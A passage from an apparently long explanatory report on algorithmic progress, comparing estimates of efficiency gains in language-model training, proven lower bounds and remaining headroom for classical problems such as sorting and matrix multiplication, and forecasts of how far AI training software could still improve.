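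Later researchers fitted one formula to many published models, which let them include models of very different quality. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for about a hundred image models in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, extends the method to text. The team gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's parameter count, training tokens and loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Their formula is the Chinchilla loss formula with a term for time:

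L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) turn actual parameters and tokens into "effective" ones. If a and b add up to 1, a model trained one year later performs as if it had e (about 2.7) times the compute, and effective compute doubles every 8.3 months.

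That is close to what the team found. The preprint gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version gives 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months across all the formulas the team tried.

The best-known figure from this work, a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, is an extrapolation that assumes a doubling every 7.5 months over those nine years. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they see no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warn that it ignores scale dependence, because recent innovations may bring little or no benefit to models much smaller than today's.

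### Catching up with the leaders

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much faster rate. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability by Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score. For each score, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall a year, and a mean weighted by the author's judgment of each score level gives 60-fold.

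| Measure | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Compute to match a 2014 translation model | 2014–2017 | 3.9 |
| Formula fitted to language models, preprint | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Same formula, conference version | 2012–2023 | 3.9 |
| Catch-up on the Intelligence Index, median | 2023–2025 | 16 |
| Catch-up on the Intelligence Index, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 60 |

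Unlike the other rows, the last two count gains from post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. They can also count distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger one, so distillation can make catching up appear to take very little compute without reducing the compute needed to train the first model at that level.

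Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a comment on the post that its rates overstate catch-up progress, because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks and because test questions leak into training text over time. He agreed that a rate of threefold a year is too low.

Each line is also fitted to only a few models. Ho reports that such fits occasionally give absurd rates, including one of 30,000-fold a year. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10-fold, with an interval of 2- to 50-fold.

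Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* begins with three rates that measure different things but look like independent confirmations of each other. The first is the eight-month halving for language models. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about four-fold a year, which corresponds to a halving time of 6 months. The third is about three-fold a year, or a halving time of 7.5 months, and comes from the falling prices of open models after dividing out cheaper hardware.

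### Compute and date rise together

Estimating progress from published models requires separating the effect of better methods from the effect of larger budgets, and the two have grown at the same time. Suppose that developers use ten times as much compute each year, and that the loss of their best model falls by 0.10 a year. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.08, better methods account for the other 0.02. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so better methods are equivalent to using 1.8 times as much compute each year. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05, better methods are equivalent to a tenfold increase each year, and this explanation fits the data as perfectly as the first.

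Only models that depart from the trend, such as a small model from a late year, can tell the two apart. But developers have reasons for choosing an unusual budget, and those reasons may be connected to how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what this does to the estimate of Ho and colleagues. He keeps only the data term of their formula and takes logarithms:

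ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β(year) × Y − β × ε

Y is the date, and ε is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that date. The rate of progress is β(year) / β, the yearly fall in the loss divided by the fall from more data. Nobody can observe ε, so the fit leaves it out, which assumes that all developers have the same methods at any given time.

If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. Developers with better methods may instead use less data, because they need less to stay ahead of their rivals. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

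Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between data and methods, using the dates and data sizes of the real models and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers' methods vary.

He then makes a first guess at the size of the bias. Experiments with fixed methods give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04, so their rate may be about nine times too high. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

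The ninefold correction is too large if taken literally. It would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to six years and reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a larger gain, 7.9-fold, from the LSTM to the modern Transformer in very small models.

Part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 probably arises because Ho and colleagues mostly left out the irreducible loss, which makes the whole loss look less responsive to data. But the same omission makes the loss look less responsive to time, so it should shrink β and β(year) by similar proportions and hardly change their ratio. Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. His argument that the estimate may be biased still holds, but the factor of nine is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

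Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) addressed part of the problem by giving each developer its own term in the regression. Across 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, they found clear differences in efficiency between developers, which contradicts the assumption that all developers have the same methods at the same time. But among the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. A fixed term for each developer captures a lasting advantage, but would miss an improvement in a developer's methods if it raised its budget in the same year.

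#### Steeper slopes look like the passage of time

Scale-dependent gains make the problem worse. If a new method has a steeper slope and developers use it with larger budgets each year, its advantage over the old method keeps growing. In a formula with one fixed exponent, that growth can only appear in the time term, where it looks like a series of new inventions.

Ho and colleagues tested for this with three versions of their formula that allowed different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91% of the variation in models held out of the fit. The alternatives typically explained 88% to 91%, so the data barely favored any one version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes parallel lines.

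The assumption of equal slopes has a large effect on the estimated gains from individual inventions. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated its gain at 7.2 for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6 for 10²² FLOP. Their term lowers the Transformer's loss by the same proportion at every scale, so the estimated gain could hardly grow with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues let the slopes differ and estimated a gain of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

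### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Whitfill recommends experiments, in which researchers choose the compute and the method themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the gains they measured with estimates from other studies for the parts they had not tested. They made this calculation once for small models and once for the leading models of 2023.

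| Source of the gain | Small models, about 10¹⁵ FLOP | Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 7.9, with modern components | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | not counted | 3.7 |
| Modern components and mixture-of-experts | 2, mixture-of-experts only | 2.6 |
| Better training text | 3 | not counted |
| Better tokenizers | 1.6 | not counted |
| Total | 76 | 3,360 |

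The first version of the paper put the larger total at 6,930. In the current version, the scale-dependent changes in the first two rows account for 88% of the 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers suggest that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

They compare 3,360 with 22,000 and suggest that better data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations might account for the remaining factor of 6.5. But only the 22,000 includes gains from better data, because the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted cannot separate better text from better use of text. Multiplying the 3,360 by the small-scale estimates for text and tokenizers gives about 16,000, which nearly closes the gap.

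The estimates also cover different periods, which widens the gap further. Gundlach and colleagues count a 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers only the nine years from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues quote Ho and colleagues' rate as 2.83-fold a year, which over eleven years would come to about 93,000-fold, or 28 times the 3,360-fold gain. The yearly rates are the fairer comparison, and 2.1 lies well inside the wide margins around 2.83.

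### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can have a high rate of progress or none at all. Their example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that mixture-of-experts halves the compute a dense Transformer needs at every scale.

The scaling laws for the two networks let us work the example through. A mixture trained with compute C performs like a dense Transformer trained with 2C. An LSTM needs (2C)^0.3881 / 106,000 times as much compute as that dense Transformer, so its compute relative to the mixture's is twice this factor. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, the gains are:

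| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2 | 1,800 |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2 | 3,200 |
| 2022 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2 | 5,500 |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 | 9,400 |

Measured against a dense Transformer, the rate of progress is 0% a year. If the reference is an LSTM, the gain grows 73% a year, even though the comparison includes no new algorithm from between 2020 and 2023. That figure holds the Transformer's budget fixed. Holding the LSTM's budget fixed instead gives 48% with the same rounded exponents. The published rate, 63%, lies between the two.

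A dense Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule is another outdated reference. Under the loss formula in the section on the two rules, the gain from correcting that rule rises from 3.4-fold at 10²² FLOP to 18-fold at 10²⁴, or about 67% a year at the same growth in compute. The 0% rate assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. If that gain instead rises 1.26-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as in Tian and colleagues' formula, the rate against a dense Transformer would be about 15% a year.

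A rate measured against an LSTM correctly describes how much compute the industry saves by not using LSTMs, but it is a poor predictor of how much better next year's method will be than this year's.

### Progress at constant compute

Measuring algorithmic progress at a fixed amount of training compute separates new methods from the growing value of old ones. Forethought makes this comparison with numbers from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With compute growing as it did historically, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. The 21,400 figure is larger than 3,360 partly because it extends to the compute levels of 2025.

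Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. In the current version of the paper, the scale-invariant changes contribute only a factor of 2.6, or one doubling in nearly six years over the same eight-year period. The Chinchilla correction contributes almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The doubling time of 13 months also depends on the starting date. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Either period is defensible, because researchers could have built the LSTM used in the experiments in 2012, but LSTMs were still the leading networks for text when the Transformer appeared in 2017.

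The post checks the result against the nanoGPT speedrun, whose entrants must train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. From the records, the author estimated that the FLOP required fell roughly 30-fold in total. This reduction accounted for almost all the improvement in training time, and software and other non-FLOP changes contributed only about 1.1-fold.

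The contest began in 2024 with a recipe like that of GPT-2, from 2019. The author therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.61-fold a year. Over the two years of the contest alone, a 30-fold gain would be more than five-fold a year.

The close match between 1.58 and 1.61 is partly luck, as the author acknowledges. The first rate includes the switch to Transformers, and the second starts after it. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. The author suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at that size and that contestants overfitted to the contest, but thinks the paper probably misses some innovations.

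A medium version of the contest, with models about three times as large, shows similar gains. This is some evidence that, over a narrow range of model sizes, the gains from methods invented since the Transformer mostly don't depend on scale.

### Whether most of the progress is in the data

Some researchers think these accounts give too much credit to network designs and training methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better training text has contributed far more than most improvements that people call algorithmic. Ho finds this plausible because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. A tenfold yearly improvement would have produced a million-fold gain over that time, and changes to attention or the use of mixture-of-experts hardly seem enough to account for it. Models also improved over the past year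 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea with public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and public text collections from the same years (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained combinations of the two with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and found the best model size for each. They could not fairly compare losses between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

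| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer training text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15, from the yearly rate | 1.57 |

The gain from better text was about three times the gain from better recipes. If the two were independent, together they would give a gain of about 44, but the yearly rate for the combination implies only about 15. This shortfall resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined separate components. It is hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent, which they base on how well the sum of a recipe effect and a text effect predicts the benchmark scores.

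Patel and Han's experiment doesn't directly contradict the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress, because its design excludes both. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best model size at each budget, so the Kaplan rule's mistake affects none of the recipes. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss and did not test different training texts. Patel and Han's result applies to benchmark scores of small Transformers since 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues' to loss since the LSTM.

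The gains from data and from model recipes may also change with scale, in opposite directions. Patel and Han say that careful selection of text matters less for large models, as Mohri and colleagues found in their filtering experiments. They add that many changes to model recipes are meant to make large runs possible. Methods that keep training stable or save memory show little or no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although a large run might fail without them. Data accounts for about two thirds of the gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, measured on a logarithmic scale, but its share could be much smaller at the amounts of compute that leading developers use.

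*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a lower estimate for data, based on reproductions of GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy matched the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection, while the original used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. The paper estimates that better text alone, at the same amount of data, was worth a factor of 2 to 4, and attributes the rest to avoiding repetition and choosing a better model size.

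Repetition cannot explain the larger factor of 12 in Patel and Han's experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. The choice of benchmark is a more likely reason. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText in their tests, although it is larger and more varied. Patel and Han suggest that little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect different numbers on tests of coding or problem-solving.

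## Remaining headroom in problems with proven lower bounds

Every gain so far is the improvement from an old algorithm to a newer one. Headroom depends on the best possible algorithm, which may still be undiscovered. For some classical problems, mathematicians can limit how fast that algorithm could be without finding it, by proving a lower bound. This is a number of steps that no algorithm for the problem can beat.

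### Why sorting takes n log n comparisons

Suppose a program sorts names by comparing two at a time. Three names can come in six orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of results. Some of the six orders would therefore produce the same results. The program would rearrange those orders in the same way and get at least one wrong, so it needs a third comparison.

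In general, n names have n! possible orders and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ of them, so k must be at least log₂(n!). Textbooks draw this as a decision tree, with a fork for each comparison and a separate branch tip for each order. For large n, log₂(n!) is about n log₂n − 1.44n, which grows as n log n. For 1,000 names, the bound is 8,530 comparisons.

Merge sort comes close to the lower bound. Merging two sorted lists with m names in total takes at most m − 1 comparisons, because each comparison puts one name in its place and the last name needs none. Sorting 1,000 names therefore takes at most 8,977 comparisons across all levels of merging, about 5% above the bound.

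The n log n lower bound for sorting covers only programs that learn the order by comparing items. Counting sort makes no comparisons; it uses each whole number as an address in memory and takes about 4n steps. Woeginger notes in *Lower bound techniques for algorithmic problems* that n log n bounds often fall to n once a program may use computed memory addresses. A lower bound therefore holds only for a particular set of permitted operations.

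### Headroom as a function of size

Headroom can be measured as the number of steps the best known algorithm takes at size n divided by the lower bound at that size, so it can change with n. For comparison sorting, it is 1.05 at a thousand items and 1.03 at a million. If the best algorithm takes n² steps and the lower bound is n, the headroom is n, so it grows from a thousand to a billion as the input does.

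The possible improvement is at most this ratio. *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) defines a lower bound as any cost that is no greater than the cost of every algorithm for the problem, so a bound can be true and still be far below the cost of the best possible algorithm.

Sorting n names also has a valid lower bound of n, since a program has to look at every name. Using n in place of log₂(n!) would raise the apparent headroom at a million names from 1.03 to 19. A large ratio may mean that a much better algorithm exists, or only that nobody has proved a strong lower bound.

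### Lower bounds for the 113 families

Sherry and Thompson's survey of 113 algorithm families found that progress was slowing, with 33% of existing families improving in the 1970s and only 7% in the 2010s. In her 2021 MIT master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu asked whether many families had reached their limits. For each one, she searched the literature for the best proven lower bound and compared it with the best known algorithm.

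In matrix chain multiplication, the running time of the best known algorithm grows at the same rate as the proven lower bound. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a row of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. With matrices of 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, multiplying the first two first takes 432 multiplications, and starting with the last two takes 280. For n matrices, trying every order takes exponential time. A method from 1973 takes on the order of n³ steps, and one from the early 1980s takes on the order of n log n. In the 1990s two teams proved lower bounds of n log n, which ended the search for a better exponent.

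| Best known algorithm ÷ lower bound | Share of families |
|---|---|
| Constant (asymptotically optimal) | 64% |
| Grows with n, but more slowly than n | 15% |
| Grows as fast as n or faster | 21% |

In 82 families, both the algorithm and the bound are polynomial and at least linear. The two match in 50 of these, with 32 at n, 12 at n log n and 6 at n². Only four of the 113 families could still jump from exponential to polynomial time or make a leap of similar size. The gap is wide for some famous problems, such as integer factoring and graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks have the same structure). Liu found only the trivial bound of n, the time it takes to read the input, for these two problems, and nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for either.

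Combining the first two rows, Liu describes more than three-quarters of the problems as very close to optimal. That is generous for the second row, where the gap can be as large as √n, a factor of 1,000 at a million items. Matrix multiplication also belongs in that row.

The first row includes NP-hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem. These are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, so Liu counts their exponential algorithms as optimal. Even if the conjecture is true, an algorithm could still improve from 2ⁿ steps to 1.5ⁿ, which is 1.8 million times fewer steps at n = 50.

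The 64% is also approximate because a few of the bounds don't fit their problem families. Liu gives a lower bound of n log n for nearest-neighbor search, but Sherry and Thompson count only log n steps for the best algorithm, which would be impossible if the bound were correct for the same task. Her bound presumably includes organizing the points beforehand. For string search, she cites a limit on the Boyer–Moore algorithm alone, which doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

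#### 64% or about half

Two later surveys from the same group give different shares. Rome and colleagues repeat the 64%, while Li and colleagues write that around half of the problems have asymptotically optimal algorithms. Both surveys cite Liu's thesis and her 2023 working paper with Sherry, Thompson and others, and neither explains the discrepancy.

The list has grown from 113 families to 118, which would lower the share only to 61% even if none of the new ones were optimal. Conjectures are a more likely reason. About 15% of Liu's bounds depend on an unproven conjecture, and she found that all the families with such bounds are optimal or nearly so. If the working paper left out these bounds, the share could fall to about 49%. This explanation is a guess, but by the same arithmetic, about 49 of the 64 percentage points are proven without conjectures.

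Optimality can explain only part of the slowdown. If 64% of the families can't improve, the 7% that improved in the 2010s were at most about a fifth of those that still could. That is well below the rate in the 1970s, when 33% of all families improved even though some were already optimal. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may also have made the easy discoveries first or turned to approximate algorithms.

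### Three families at three sizes

The table below shows the remaining headroom for comparison sorting, sequence alignment and matrix multiplication. Size is the number of names to sort, the number of characters in each of the two strings to align, or the number of rows in each matrix to multiply. The sorting figures count every comparison, but the others ignore constant factors.

| Problem and lower bound | Size 1,000 | Size 1 million | Size 1 billion |
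|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, bound of log₂(n!) | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Sequence alignment, bound of about n² (needs a conjecture) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence alignment, bound of n log n (no conjecture) | 100 | 50,000 | 33 million |
| Matrix multiplication, August 2026 exponent, bound of N² | 13 | 170 | 2,200 |
| Matrix multiplication, October 2026 exponent, bound of N² | 5.6 | 32 | 180 |

#### Sequence alignment and its conjecture

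Sequence alignment finds the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. For example, two insertions turn PREDICTION into PREDILECTION. Biologists compare DNA in the same way. The standard method, from 1968, fills in a table with one cell for every pair of positions in the two strings. It calculates each cell from its neighbors, so it takes about n² steps for two strings of length n.

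In 2015 two teams showed that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.9 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2. SETH states, roughly, that in the worst case no method for satisfiability, the problem SAT solvers work on, does much better than trying all 2ᵐ settings of a formula's m variables.

The proof splits a formula's m variables into two halves, lists all 2^(m/2) settings of each half, and encodes each list as a string. The minimum number of changes needed to turn one string into the other shows whether some pair of settings makes the formula true. Each string has length n of roughly 2^(m/2), so an alignment method that took n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95m) steps, which would contradict SETH.

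Liu treats SETH as true because most computer scientists believe it. If it is false, the headroom at a billion characters could be anything up to 33 million. Researchers rely on such conjectures because they have few alternatives. According to a course project on MIT OpenCourseWare, unconditional proofs for problems of this kind are beyond current complexity theory. In Liu's data, every lower bound proven after the 2000s is conditional.

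#### Matrix multiplication in late 2026

The exponent of 2.371177 that Dupont and colleagues reported in August 2026 stood for less than two months. OpenAI published a bound of 2.258 and then, on October 2, one of 9/4, or 2.25, both from an unnamed internal model. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's mathematical results, notes that the proof of 9/4 does not construct an algorithm and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. These results reduced the headroom at a million rows from 170 to 32 without making any program faster.

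*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that the ingredients of its proof of the 9/4 bound cannot give a lower exponent. A different approach might still do better.

An OpenAI preprint published on November 24 claims that multiplying two N × N matrices takes at least N^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the argument starts from a network that finds duplicates in a list by sorting it and comparing neighboring entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one that is smaller than a lower bound for finding duplicates allows.

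If the proof is right, the last row of the table should be 1 at every size, and the headroom of 32 at a million rows would be due entirely to a weak lower bound. A weak bound probably also explains the headroom for longest common subsequence, the problem of finding the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in two strings. Liu lists only the trivial bound of n for it, although the MIT project reports that SETH limits it in the same way as sequence alignment.

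The claim still needs checking. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the computer-checked part of the proof covers only methods without division, and that nobody had announced an independent review when the preprint came out. Kasanmascheff also reports a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which contradicts this one. The complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2, because the only general bound until then came from the size of the answer.

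Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers noticed a second claim of this kind in the preprint: finding duplicates with general logic circuits takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, so the improvement would be small but the first of its kind in decades. This result also awaits verification.

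### What the ratio leaves out

Even when an algorithm's exponent cannot be improved, its operation count at a particular size can be far above the lower bound. For multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the claimed bound is about 1.5 billion multiplications. The best mixture of Strassen's method and the schoolbook method uses about a trillion, or 670 times as many. Nobody knows how much a better algorithm could reduce that factor. For 4 × 4 matrices, the claimed bound is 12 multiplications, fewer than the 16 entries in the product, while the best known method uses 48.

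Reducing constant factors can also improve algorithms that are already asymptotically optimal, such as counting sort. Gains that leave the asymptotic complexity unchanged can be very large, such as CPLEX's 43,500-fold speedup on the production-planning model.

Rome and colleagues found that in 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best in both time and memory. In those families, both the fastest usable algorithm and the remaining headroom depend on how much memory the user has.

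Liu's bounds apply to exact algorithms that run one step at a time. Li and colleagues found that allowing some error raises the share of problems solvable in linear time from 35% to 43% and gives polynomial algorithms for between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems in their list. They also cite a thesis that found at least one parallel algorithm for more than half of the problems. Using many processors typically speeds up a calculation 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer and up to about a million-fold on a supercomputer, though it does not reduce the total work.

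### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Measuring headroom as a ratio assumes that a best possible algorithm exists, but some problems have none. Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, proved in 1967, shows that for these problems every program can be beaten by a much faster one on all but a finite number of inputs. The faster program can be beaten by the same margin, and so on without end. The margin can be as large as one likes, such as reducing the number of steps to its logarithm.

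Blum's proof builds such a problem artificially. It goes through all possible programs in order and defines the correct answers so that any program that runs too fast gets at least one wrong. Computing the answers means working through this list of programs. A program that has stored the relevant facts about the first hundred can skip them, which saves an enormous amount of time on large inputs. A program with facts about the first thousand is faster still, and because the list is infinite, there is always a faster program.

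This kind of speedup is impossible for sorting, maximum subarray or any other family with matching bounds, because the lower bound proves that no algorithm can be more than a constant factor faster. Matrix multiplication has a weaker form of it among methods built from identities like Strassen's. According to the encyclopedia article *Asymptotically optimal algorithm*, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that for any one such identity, there is another with a slightly lower exponent. The exponents approach a limit, so the gains eventually become negligible, unlike those in Blum's theorem.

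Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, has the opposite implication, because it comes within a constant factor of the fastest algorithm for any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits about 1/2^ℓ of the time, and checks every answer they produce. If the fastest factoring program has ℓ bits and takes t steps, including the check, universal search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps.

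The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the number, so universal search is asymptotically optimal for factoring. In that sense, factoring has had no headroom for half a century, even though nobody knows how fast the best algorithm is. But for a 125-byte program, the factor is 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹, which makes the method useless.

Marcus Hutter later avoided the large multiplier with a method that searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and always concentrates on the program with the best proven running time. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history, describes the method's running time as at most 1 + ε times that of the fastest program, for any positive ε, plus a fixed amount of time that doesn't depend on the input. This does not contradict Blum's theorem, because the comparison covers only programs whose speed can be proved. The fixed time "may be huge", and for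 a problem of any practical size it would far exceed the time an ordinary algorithm takes.

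## Remaining headroom in AI training

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the computation needed to train a language model. The proof for sorting starts from an exact definition of the task, and predicting the next token of human writing has no such definition. Some best method must exist for any fixed computing budget, because a computer with limited memory can run only a finite number of different programs, but nobody knows how to calculate how well that method would perform.

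The limits of hardware are easier to estimate than those of software, because physics sets them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At about ten erasures per operation, an ordinary chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 3 million times as many as today's chips. No comparable law covers software, so forecasters start from the human brain, a learner that already exists.

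### The comparison with human learning

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how far AI software could improve before progress stalls. Software here means everything except compute, including algorithms and training data. Davidson and Houlden start from a future system that can do all the work of AI researchers, which they define as being able to replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that training this system takes 10²⁸ FLOP.

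Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Becoming an expert takes a person about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, and so about 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 10²⁸ for training the AI system. If the system does as much useful research per operation as a brain does, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the system's training, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. Because both compute figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

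They then estimate how much better than human learning the best possible software could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
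| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Faster communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the rows gives a gain of about 7,000 times at the low end and 90 trillion times at the high end, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure from 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with human learning gives their total of 6 to 16. They equate this to 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software) has recently grown about tenfold a year.

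Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork. The widest range in the table, for training data, comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections and takes in perhaps 10⁹ "data points" by the age of 30, at one a second. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, a language model with about 260 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens would reach the same loss as a network with the brain's size and data, using roughly 50,000 times less compute. Nobody thinks a model that small learns as much as a person, and the brain has some 6,000 times as many connections as the largest model used to fit the formula had parameters. Davidson and Houlden concede that the best balance between size and data may be completely different for a brain.

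Multiplying seven separate gains may also overstate the total, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined components of small Transformers. Davidson and Houlden caution that the headroom they estimate is far larger than the biggest documented gain in training efficiency they cite, which is 2 orders of magnitude in three years for matching GPT-2.

This estimate depends on the scale of the starting model. Forethought's research note uses the same brain figure but starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. This puts the gap to human learning at 5 orders of magnitude and the total headroom at 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Every tenfold increase in the compute assumed for the starting model adds one order of magnitude to the headroom, even if the software stays the same.

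### Across or up

Suppose we plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes for today's best training method and, below it, for the best possible method. The horizontal gap between the lines is how much compute a developer could save while keeping today's loss, and the vertical gap is how much they could improve performance on today's compute budget.

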